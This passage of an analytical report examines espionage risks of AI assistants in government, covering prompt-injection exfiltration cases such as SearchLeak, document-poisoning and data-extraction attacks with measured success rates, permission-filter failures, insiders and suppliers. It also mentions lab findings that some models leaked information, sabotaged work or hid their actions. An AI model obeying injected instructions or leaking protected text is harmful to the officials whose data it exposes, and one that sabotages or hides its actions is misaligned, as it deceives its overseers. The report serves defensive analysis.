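In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2026-42824, in the business version of Copilot's search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with a search query embedded in a link to Microsoft's own website. When the user clicked the link, Copilot treated the query as the user's instructions, searched their email and put what it found into the address of an image.

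Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. Microsoft's list of approved sites included its search engine, Bing, which has a service that fetches an image from any address. Bing therefore passed the stolen text to the attacker's server.

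| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | An email | A link |
| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click the link |
| Why the check on the answer failed | It missed one format | It ran too late |
| Approved service that passed on the data | Microsoft Teams | Bing |
| Severity score | 9.3 or 7.5 | 6.5 |

SearchLeak is closely related to indirect prompt injection, but the attacker's text arrived in a link rather than a document. Its first step also requires a different defence. Keeping outside email away from the model would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak. SearchLeak would probably have failed if Copilot had waited for the user to confirm the query, but that check would probably not have stopped EchoLeak.

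Both attacks sent data out by almost the same route. A list of approved sites offers little protection if one of those sites will contact any other site on request, and Microsoft's list still had this weakness a year after EchoLeak. Varonis recommends checking every approved site for this behavior.

In both cases the attacker could access whatever the user could. For SearchLeak this included calendars, shared files and emails containing one-time login codes, which an attacker could use to log in as the user.

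Microsoft called SearchLeak critical, although its score of 6.5 is only medium. The score was lower because the attack required a click, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US database, but The Next Web says the database entry also shows 6.5. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

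Varonis had already demonstrated a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. Its researchers were surprised that the same first step worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards.

### Poisoning the document collection

An intelligence service may gain more from misleading a ministry than from stealing its files. If a poisoned document led the assistant to tell a desk officer that a port agreement expires a year later than it does, the ministry might miss the deadline to renew it. The attacker doesn't need to get any data out of the network, so poisoning could also work on a classified network with no internet connection, as long as the network takes in some documents from outside.

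Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that a few planted texts could make a model give false answers. For each of a set of factual questions, they chose a false answer and added five texts supporting it to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The attackers in this test could not read the collection or query the model.

Five texts can be enough because the search discards almost everything else. The search must return the planted text for the chosen question, and the model must base its answer on it. In the earlier three-number example, the real port agreement had a similarity score of 0.96. A planted passage that scored 0.98 would rank above it, and the two million chunks on other subjects would not affect that ranking.

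According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only if the search returns more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. The expiry date will therefore be much easier to falsify if it appears in only one file than if the ministry mentions it in many documents.

Many assistants are also more complex than the one in the 2024 test. They cut documents into chunks and use a reranker, a second model that compares each retrieved chunk with the question and keeps the best ones. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o on the same kind of questions. The attack succeeded 88% of the time with a simple search and 13% of the time with chunking and reranking.

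An attack designed for the more complex system succeeded 92% of the time, and the share of questions that the assistant answered correctly fell from 45% to 14%. The older attack's 13% success rate therefore mostly shows that it was poorly suited to newer systems. That rate may also be higher against a ministry's assistant, because the test split documents into chunks of at most 512 characters, or about 80 words. A typical government index uses longer chunks, which would break up a planted document less.

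The choice of model and search method also affects how often poisoning succeeds. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), it succeeded 46.7% of the time with GPT-5.3, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4. All three rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests a small number of trials, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates. The attack worked only if the search returned two planted documents together. Searches using embeddings alone did this in 38% of attempts, while hybrid search, which usually combines embeddings with keyword matching, never did. Hybrid search is a simple improvement, though it was tested here only against an attack that needs two documents.

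These experiments used public questions, mostly about general facts. Officials asking about their own work may notice a wrong answer or check the linked source. But they use the assistant partly to avoid reading the sources, and a good forgery would support the false answer if they did check.

An attacker could plant text in any source that the index takes in, such as contractors' reports, public web pages or attachments that officials save to a shared drive. An insider could plant it directly. Officials might then repeat the error in their own documents. Once a briefing note in which the desk officer repeats the false date enters the index, deleting the planted text will not remove the error.

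### Filters and warnings

The most common defence against prompt injection is a filter that inspects incoming text. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise a 95% detection rate, because in web security that is a failing grade. If a filter catches 95% of malicious emails, an attacker who sends 20 different versions has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of getting at least one past it, assuming that the attempts are independent. Real attempts often aren't, but a version that works once will probably work on every mailbox behind the same filter.

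A list of forbidden phrases is even weaker, since an attacker can always reword an instruction to avoid them. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that attackers can also hide instructions in puzzles that a small filtering model can't solve but the main model can. An operator could use a filter as capable as the main model, but every question would then take longer and cost more to answer. Red Hat regards filters as a backup defense.

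Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested defences against poisoning in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They planted one false text for each of 100 questions and used a language model to judge whether the assistant's answer endorsed the falsehood.

| Defence | Answers that endorsed the falsehood |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 55 |
| KeywordAgg, which reads each passage separately and combines the results | 20 |
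| TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts | 7 |

The warning made the assistant easier to fool. On a second set of questions, it also raised the number of falsehoods the assistant endorsed from 35 to 61, while TrustRAG cut the number to 11. Dahal and Xiong used a fairly small model from 2024 for most of their tests, so a newer model might respond better to the warning. A ministry should test such a warning before relying on it.

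Their study also shows why it is not enough to count blocked attacks. A defence can change a correct answer into the attacker's answer, so its real benefit is

net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced.

On the second set, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 responses but added it to 20 others, for no net reduction. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 and found that many of the responses that gained the false answer mentioned it only to question it. By their count, TrustRAG prevented 16 successful attacks and introduced six, a net reduction of ten.

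Attackers can defeat a detector by planting more text. One detector, which checked search scores for unusual patterns, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that each used a single planted text. It caught none of the attacks that used five, presumably because the planted passages filled the results and no longer stood out.

That detector made the assistant refuse to answer if the scores looked suspicious, and Dahal and Xiong had set it to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean searches. At that rate, GenAI.mil's first 57 million prompts would have produced about 570,000 needless refusals if each had led to a search. With TrustRAG, 12 more answers in 100 on the second set of questions contained the attacker's false answer even though the researchers had planted nothing, though some of these may also have only mentioned it.

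TrustRAG does much worse against an attack designed for complex systems. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 69% of the time against TrustRAG with GPT-4o, compared with 92% with no defence. Against three other defences, it succeeded between 73% and 84% of the time.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers had rarely tested defences against attackers who knew about them. In 42 of the 64 attack studies it reviewed, the attack started with planted content, but only four of the 56 defence studies dealt with that stage. This suggests that researchers have neglected a simple defence, although the number of studies is weak evidence of which defence works best. A ministry can limit who may add documents to the index, record where each document came from, and give a contract from its own registry more weight than a web page. The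 records also let it find and remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile.

### Separation, exits and restricted designs

David C, citing work by Microsoft, says that marking outside text as untrusted makes injection harder, but this still depends on the model following the marks. A stricter approach is to keep outside emails out of any request that also uses internal documents. Reddy and Gujral think this could have blocked EchoLeak, and say Microsoft has reportedly added options to exclude outside communications in some cases. They concede that Copilot might then miss relevant information. The desk officer would certainly notice the missing information, since much of the port correspondence comes from a foreign embassy.

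Blocking the routes by which data can leave is less disruptive. The chat window can block any web image or link that the model writes. Officials would lose some convenience, but the assistant could still read everything it needs. This rule is also simpler to enforce than a list of approved sites, which failed in both Copilot attacks. However, it must cover every route, including web searches and any connector that sends messages, and it does nothing about poisoning.

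Agents need tighter limits because they can do more harm. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model could use any tool connected to it. Ordinary software should therefore restrict what the model can do, because its fixed rules don't depend on the model's judgement.

One proposed rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has read the embassy's email could then open only what the embassy is allowed to see. This would protect the fallback offer, but the officer could no longer ask the assistant to compare the embassy's proposal with the ministry's position, which is the kind of task it is for. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

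A less restrictive design would divide the work between two models. The first would read the email with no access to tools or internal files, and could return only a few fixed items, such as a date and a price. The second would compare those items with the ministry's documents without seeing the email. A date cannot contain hidden instructions, though it could be false. The officer would lose the tone and detail of the message, which may matter a good deal in a negotiation.

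### Whether the flaw can be fixed

David C thinks it is "very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated". Filters, training and labels are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. David C therefore advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk, reduce the damage it can do, and watch for failed attempts to use tools, which may be a sign that an attacker is still refining an attack.

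Six months earlier, Gruss had been more hopeful. He told Goldman that the basic flaw was the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a new design could separate them more clearly. He said this could be done in the models, which was an area of active research, or through mandatory safeguards in the software around them.

David C and the NCSC disagree mainly about the model. Both recommend safeguards in the surrounding software, and a system that keeps outside text away from private data can be secure against theft even if its model is easy to fool. The NCSC argues persuasively that today's models can't guarantee the separation of instructions from data. Its argument is weaker as a prediction, because a future model might process the two differently, and training might make failures rare enough for some uses. David C gives no figures for how much current methods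 reduce the risk.

Even a complete technical fix might take many years to spread. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites, nearly 30 years after it first appeared. Lilli, however, was still vulnerable to it in 2026.

For now, David C suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, it may not be a good use for a language model. The ministry could apply this advice to individual files by keeping its fallback offer out of any assistant that also reads outside email. The desk officer would then have to compare the offer with the embassy's proposal without the assistant's help.

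## Compromised accounts, excessive permissions and insiders

A spy with a valid login can directly ask the assistant to search for information, without hiding instructions in an email. A foreign service may have stolen an official's password, or the official may work for that service. In either case, the account's permissions determine what the assistant can find.

### One question instead of days of browsing

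If a foreign service steals the desk officer's login, the intruder can ask the assistant what the ministry is willing to offer for the port and get a summary with links. Without an assistant, the intruder would look through the mailbox and shared drives for promising folder names, try keywords and read files one by one. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) describes this difference for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

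An account can often open more than its user realises. People share a folder with the whole organisation for one project and forget about it, or stay in a group after changing jobs. If an officer's account can open 100,000 documents, including 100 it should not have access to, an intruder opening 300 a day at random would find one of those 100 about every three days. With an AI assistant that searches by meaning, the intruder could find the useful one immediately.

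Varonis, which sells software that tightens permissions, gives no measurements. Comparing an assistant with browsing also overstates the assistant's advantage, because intruders could already use keyword search and scripts. The assistant's main advantages are that the intruder doesn't need to know the ministry's jargon or read the files.

The two methods also leave different traces.

| | Manual search | Search through an assistant |
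|---|---|---|
| Typical record | Dozens of opened files and folders across several systems | A few questions |
| Obvious warning sign | An unusual number of files | An unusual subject for that person |
| Evidence of purpose | Investigators must infer it from the files | The question, in the person's own words |
| Main gap | Records may be scattered across systems | The log may omit the chunks that the assistant retrieved |

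Varonis warns that monitoring rules that track opened files may miss an intruder who uses an assistant. That seems right for a security team that hasn't changed its rules, but a team that reads the assistant's own log may have better evidence than before.

### Permissions copied into the index

A search that ranks passages by similarity does not check who is asking. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested a system shared by several customers, and without a permission check it leaked one customer's data to another in 98–100% of attempts. The labels on indexed passages that prevent this are copied from the original documents' permissions, so if those are too broad, the labels will be too.

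The copy can also go out of date. When the desk officer moves to another post, an administrator removes the officer from the port group, but the index keeps the old list until its next update. If the ministry makes 1,000 such changes a day and updates the index daily, each change waits half a day on average, so about 500 permissions are out of date at any moment. The ministry could check the original file system each time someone asks a question, though this would slow the answers. The ministry would also have to deal with text still stored in the officer's old projects and conversations.

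Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, blame storing text and permissions in separate systems for searches that return forbidden text. In their simulation, two searches in 1,000 returned such text when application software applied the permissions, and none did when the database applied them. This is weak evidence of how often real systems fail, because the result depends on which software faults the simulation included.

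Some chunks may have no label. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies that also ran its own tests, found that when 12.5% of labels were missing and the software treated unlabelled text as open to everyone, models copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. It is safer to hide unlabelled text until somebody labels it. But if 1% of the ministry's two million chunks had no label, this rule would hide 20,000 of them, and officials would soon ask for exceptions.

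### Checks during the search

The software can remove chunks the officer is not permitted to see either before or after it ranks the matches. Suppose it keeps the 20 best matches and all 20 come from a file that is restricted for that officer. If a permitted chunk is in 21st place, the officer gets it when the software filters first, but gets nothing when it filters after ranking.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested permission checks on the notes that assistants store about earlier conversations. Without a check, 82% of 100,000 searches passed forbidden items to the model, compared with none of 200,000 when the check came before ranking. Checking first also raised the share of permitted material found by about 30 percentage points, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Filtering after ranking worked equally well in this test, where the 20 best matches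 always included enough permitted items.

Filtering out restricted records after a search can also leak their contents, as *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) demonstrated in widely used databases. In PostgreSQL, hidden records can affect how long a search takes. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, they can affect the scores of the results a user is allowed to see. By combining many such clues, a legitimate user could reconstruct whole hidden records in PostgreSQL and approximate text in the other two.

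Espiritu works for MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the work appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. The attacks need precise control over the search, and an official who can only type questions into a chat window has much less of it. The model's delays would also make the timing harder to measure. The risk is probably greater where an assistant lets users or agents write database queries.

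Telling users that an assistant has withheld content can itself reveal information. Microsoft has told administrators that Copilot will show users a standard message when a policy has kept some content from it. That message concerns policies on what Copilot may process, but a need-to-know filter raises the same problem. If an insider asks about informants in the port authority and the assistant replies that it has withheld some content, the insider learns that there is probably something to find. If the assistant doesn't mention the withheld content, an honest officer may think an incomplete answer is complete. The message seems worth the risk for most files, but not for files about secret sources.

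### Checks on the finished answer

Some systems give the model access to restricted text and check its answer before the user sees it. This is the weakest check, because a model can reveal a secret without copying any text.

*Protection Is Not One Event* tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The filter stopped all copying of long passages. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After one question, the attacker had recovered only 3.3%, so a one-question test would have made the filter look very effective. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 51 allowed the attacker one question, and only 11 let the attacker ask several and adapt them.

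*Permit* (2026) adds that a model can recombine or infer information that a filter has removed. Checking the answer is still a useful backup, for example to catch names on a list, but the main protection has to be withholding from the model any text the user is not allowed to read.

### Answers that mix levels or lose their labels

An officer may have the right to read every chunk behind an answer and still share the answer with someone who doesn't. Suppose 40 people may read the port agreement, 60 may read the helicopter plan, and 12 may read both. Only those 12 should see an answer that draws on both documents. In symbols, if Rᵢ is the set of people who may read chunk i, the answer's permitted readers are

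R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ,

the people who appear in every set. But if the answer arrives as unlabelled text, the officer may paste it into a note that all 60 can open.

Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, an opinion piece by Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, describes a worse case, in which the search retrieves a document above an analyst's clearance and the analyst sees only a summary. The summary is itself a spill of classified information, and the analyst may have no way of knowing.

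Software could give each answer the strictest label of any chunk the model received. This is safe, but it would label an answer about canteen opening hours secret if one of the five chunks the model received was secret. Officials who saw this often would stop taking the labels seriously. Labelling the answer according to only the chunks the model used would be more precise, but it is hard to prove that a chunk had no influence.

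The same problem arises when an assistant writes to several people. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that an assistant drafting an email to three colleagues should use only documents that everyone involved is allowed to read. This rule follows directly from need-to-know, but it is inconvenient because a discussion between twelve offices might leave the assistant with very little to use.

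Wilcom prefers one index with detailed labels to separate indexes, which duplicate data and lose context. That is reasonable for most documents, but the identities of secret sources belong in a separate index.

Labels also work only if software enforces them. In January 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, and that Microsoft has released a fix. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault.

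Microsoft told CyberGuy, a consumer technology outlet, that the affected emails were ones the user had written and stored in those two folders, so the fault seems not to have shown anyone a colleague's mail. But the assistant still received text that the organisation had tried to keep from it, and that text might then have ended up in a prompt log.

### The US Army's memo on NGC2

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype reached testing in 2025 without some of these basic controls. NGC2 is a battlefield communications and data network, not an AI assistant, but it also brings many users and data sources together. According to a Reuters article by Stone, an internal Army memo from early September 2025 said, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The memo warned that an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access.

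BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that the memo described "fundamental security" problems and advised treating the system as a "very high risk". Anduril, the defence company leading the work, had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses.

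In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with the software company Palantir, to lead NGC2's common data layer, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Army evidently thought the problems described in the memo could be fixed, though the award doesn't show that Anduril had fixed them. Together, those problems would be ideal for a spy with a valid login, because the system would neither limit nor record what the spy read.

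### Copying documents by asking questions

A user can try to copy a collection in bulk by getting the assistant to repeat the passages, or chunks, it retrieves. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks of this kind, using 200 questions for each. The table shows the results for two of them on emails from Enron, the bankrupt US energy company. The percentages are shares of the maximum number of chunks that 200 questions could have returned.

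| Model | Pirates of the RAG | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% |

The results roughly follow a simple rule:

leakage ≈ coverage × compliance,

where coverage is the share of the possible chunks that the questions retrieved, and compliance is the share of questions that got the model to repeat what it had retrieved. For Pirates of the RAG, coverage was 85.7% with GPT-5.1 and 75.4% with DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-5.1 complied 99% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 12%, so the rule predicts leakage of about 85% and 9%.

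A ministry that switched models to stop one attack might therefore make another more effective. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that were better at following instructions, a quality buyers want, tended to leak more.

Even at these percentages, an attacker would need about 450,000 questions to copy all two million of the ministry's chunks. If each question returns five chunks, 200 questions return at most 1,000, and 88.3% of that is 883, or 0.04% of the total. However, 883 chunks amount to about 440 pages, which might be everything the ministry has on the port talks.

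In November 2026, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues reported in *SNAPRAG* that a newer attack recovered up to 96.9% of a test collection within a fixed number of questions. They also tested it on five systems that screened both questions and answers. It beat earlier attacks on four of them, with recovery rates from 50.7% to 96.3%.

The attackers in these tests could search the whole collection. If a ministry's permission filters work, the same attack could copy only what the account is allowed to read. It would still be dangerous, because the attacker could copy that material quickly and some accounts have very broad access.

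Defences worked well against attacks that openly asked for stored text. In one setup with DeepSeek-V3, Zhang and colleagues cut leakage from all six attacks to 2% or less by using a second model to screen out suspicious questions. When they disguised the requests as ordinary tasks, leakage rose to as much as 59.6%. A further check for copied text in the answers reduced the highest leakage rate to 30%.

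*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) also found that screening failed against questions that looked ordinary. The strongest of the four defences tested withheld passages that were not similar enough to the question. A strict similarity threshold stopped nearly all extraction but also made the search miss many passages that honest users needed.

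Neither study's defences included a daily limit on how many passages one account can retrieve. Such a limit would make it hard to copy a whole index but would do little to protect the few pages on the port.

### Learning whether a document is present

Sometimes a foreign service already has a document and wants to know whether the ministry has it too. For example, it may suspect that one of its own officials is passing papers to the ministry. If the ministry's assistant can answer detailed questions about a paper that only three people received, those three people become suspects. Researchers call this kind of test membership inference.

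Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried it with 30 yes-or-no questions about each document. They chose questions that should be easy to answer with the document and hard without it. The score was

(c − λu) / 30,

where c is the number of correct answers, u is the number of times the assistant said it didn't know, and λ is a penalty. With λ = 1, 27 correct answers and one "I don't know" give a score of 0.87, while 14 correct answers and eight "I don't know" replies give 0.2.

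Researchers tested a method for detecting whether a document is stored in a collection, using collections of scientific and medical papers and four small open models. The method scored a stored document higher than an absent one 93% to 99.5% of the time. When set to wrongly flag 1% of absent documents, it detected 26% to 91% of stored ones. Two detectors of suspicious questions flagged only 1.2% and 5% of the method's questions, and testing a document cost less than two cents.

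A positive result can be wrong. Suppose the method detects half of stored documents and wrongly flags 1% of absent ones. If the foreign service already thought there was a 10% chance that the ministry had the paper, a positive result raises that estimate to about 85%. If its initial estimate was 0.1%, a positive result raises it to only about 5%. The method is therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for checking thousands of papers.

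The method is hard to defend against because the questions are genuine. Naseh and colleagues point out that an assistant could hide what it holds by answering badly, but that would make it useless. Some of their wrong results occurred because the model could answer without the target document, using its training data or similar documents. The contents of a secret paper are unlikely to be in the training data, so the method might work better on one, unless the same facts appear in many of the ministry's files.

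The method works only if the assistant is allowed to use the document when answering questions from that account. This is another reason to keep papers from secret sources in a separate index.

### What insiders could do with an assistant

An insider knows which secrets matter and has a believable reason to ask about many of them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists the access that several well-known insiders had. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who spied for Moscow, had access to counterintelligence files and information from human sources. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba, knew the identities of US covert agents. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin were contractor employees who took classified material without working for a foreign service.

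All of them had permission to see secrets, so a clearance alone is not enough protection. Need-to-know also limits how many people could betray any one secret. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing secrets to a foreign service in a given year. The chance that at least one of n readers does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is about 0.2% for 20 readers and 18% for 2,000.

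The worst failure would be for an assistant to reveal a human source's identity to staff who are cleared but don't need to know it. Aalok Mehta has raised a similar concern about models trained on classified data, but an assistant with faulty filters could make the same mistake without such training. If it mentioned a deputy harbour master who attended a meeting in March, a foreign service could probably identify the source even without a name. There seems to be no public case of this, but each step is plausible.

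Hanssen's case shows how useful a search tool can be to a spy. In the late 1990s he searched the FBI's computerised case files for his own name, home address and terms such as "dead drop" (a hidden place for exchanging material) to see whether the bureau suspected him. He later told a commission that any clerk in the bureau could have found secrets on that system. With an AI assistant, he could have asked whether any investigation resembled his own activities instead of guessing keywords.

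Montes spied for about 16 years, mostly by memorising documents at work and typing them up at home. She was limited by how much she could read and remember. An assistant that condensed a hundred reports into one page would have helped with both, and security checks for copied files would not have caught her.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that agencies should also treat AI models as possible insiders. In laboratory tests, some models have leaked information, sabotaged work or hidden what they were doing. Most insider-risk rules cover only people, so Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in realistic conditions, monitor them continuously and be able to withdraw their access quickly. They acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use than in artificial tests. The better-documented danger for the ministry is still that a hostile document will cause the assistant to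 misuse an official's access.

### Whether logs expose insiders sooner

An assistant could make insiders easier to catch, because a spy who uses one leaves questions in a central log, often in plain words. Wilcom recommends recording who asked each question, which model answered, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. If someone in the catering office asked about human sources, an investigator could find the evidence in that record instead of searching several file servers.

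Past cases suggest that collecting such records isn't enough to catch an insider. The FBI's system recorded Hanssen's searches, but the bureau identified him only after it obtained a file on the spy from a Russian source. The searches then became evidence against him. Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst who gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, also left a trail of searches on a classified network. Investigators learned of the leak because Manning had confided in a stranger online, and prosecutors later used the search records.

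Those agencies had no software that could read every question and compare it with the person's job. The operator of a modern assistant could run such software, but false alarms would limit how well it works. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest users each week, investigators in a ministry of 5,000 people would have five false alarms to check, which they could handle. Among GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users there would be 1,700, and many investigators would probably start to ignore them.

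The method would work best against insiders who stray from their own subject, as Hanssen did when he searched for his own name. It would have been less useful against Montes, a senior Cuba analyst whose questions about Cuba would have looked like part of her job.

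## Exposure through suppliers, hosting and network traffic

Many people outside the government have some access to its assistants. One company trains the model, another may run the servers, and a third may connect the model to the agency's files. A foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack someone at any of these companies. It could also watch the encrypted traffic between officials and the assistant without a supplier's help.

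### Who outside the agency can reach the data

What a supplier can see depends on where the assistant runs. The table compares a public chatbot with assistants that run on a government cloud and on a classified network with no internet connection. The integrator is the company that builds the model into the agency's other software. Contracts vary, so the entries describe typical arrangements.

| Outsider | Public chatbot | Government cloud | Isolated classified network |
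|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, files and answers, because it runs the service | Often nothing after it delivers the model | Nothing after it delivers the model |
| Cloud host | Text on its servers, if an administrator misuses their access | The same, with vetted staff and stricter logging | The same, but only through cleared staff |
| Integrator | Usually not involved | Often the index, connectors and logs | The same, but only through cleared staff |
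| Maintenance staff and subcontractors | Whatever the provider allows | System settings and logs, sometimes through a supervisor | System settings and logs, through cleared staff |
| Someone watching the network | Size and timing of the traffic | The same, if officials connect over an outside network | Very little without tapping a government line |

The hosting provider is the hardest outsider to keep away from an assistant's data. Encryption protects text in storage and on its way to the server, but the server normally has to decrypt a prompt before the model can use it. An administrator with full control of the machine could copy the prompt at that point. A hosting provider's mistake can also expose many customers at once, as in the 2023 theft of officials' email from Microsoft's cloud.

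A developer may see much less of what users enter. Claude Gov is a version of Anthropic's model for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors and cannot view the prompts. A monitoring feature gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either.

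The integrator often has more access than the developer and is harder to replace. Palantir hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, expected the rest of the change to be slow because the department would have to undo each integration separately and put the new model through security reviews. A ministry that changes its model may therefore keep the same integrator, with the same access to its files, for years.

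Suppliers also increase the number of people who could betray the agency. If 500 supplier employees have access to its text, and each has the same 1 in 10,000 annual chance of passing secrets as the officials in the earlier example, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 5%.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft relies on a global workforce, so it hired "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances, to carry out the foreign engineers' instructions.

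An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system. Microsoft and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, stressed that the foreign staff had no direct access. But if escorts run commands they don't understand, the engineer who writes them has much the same power as someone with a login. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell".

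The systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, said any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the NSA, said he and his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that".

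Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who says he helped develop the arrangement, considered the remaining risk minimal because of audit logs and other safeguards. Logs can help investigators afterwards, but they don't stop a harmful command, and reading them takes more expertise than many of the escorts have. ProPublica's findings are strong evidence of an opportunity for espionage, but they don't show that China used it.

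The Pentagon had little chance to judge the risk. Microsoft said it had described the escorts in documents it submitted to the government, but DISA did not know about them until ProPublica asked. ProPublica later obtained one of Microsoft's security plans and reported that it did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the Defense Department's cloud that July. ProPublica reported that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote that engineers "from any country" outside the United States should never maintain or access the department's systems. The department's September rules were less strict. According to ProPublica, they allow staff from "non-adversarial countries" to work under escort. The escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned, and the cloud company must log the identities of the escort and the worker,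 the worker's country, and every command and changed setting.

These rules deal with the worst weakness, supervisors who could not understand the work. Some risk remains because China could recruit an engineer in a friendly country. The rules also make escorting less attractive to suppliers, because an escort who can check an engineer's commands can probably do much of the engineer's job.

The problem may extend beyond the Defense Department. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves civilian agencies. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record about whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not respond. A ministry that buys an assistant should ask who will write the maintenance commands, where those people work, and who will check what they write.

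### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon argued that a company's power to change its own model could be a security risk. The dispute began over a contract in which the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

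Emil Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. As signs of hostility, he cited the company's contract demands, its statements to the press, and an executive's questions about Claude's use in one operation.

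Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. The delivered files don't change on their own, and the company can't update them remotely. To make changes, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. Its lawyer also told the appeals court that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

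The government then changed its argument. In mid-March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of new versions, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and Lin wrote that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. In her view, the government's case therefore rested only on the Pentagon's distrust of a company that had publicly criticised it.

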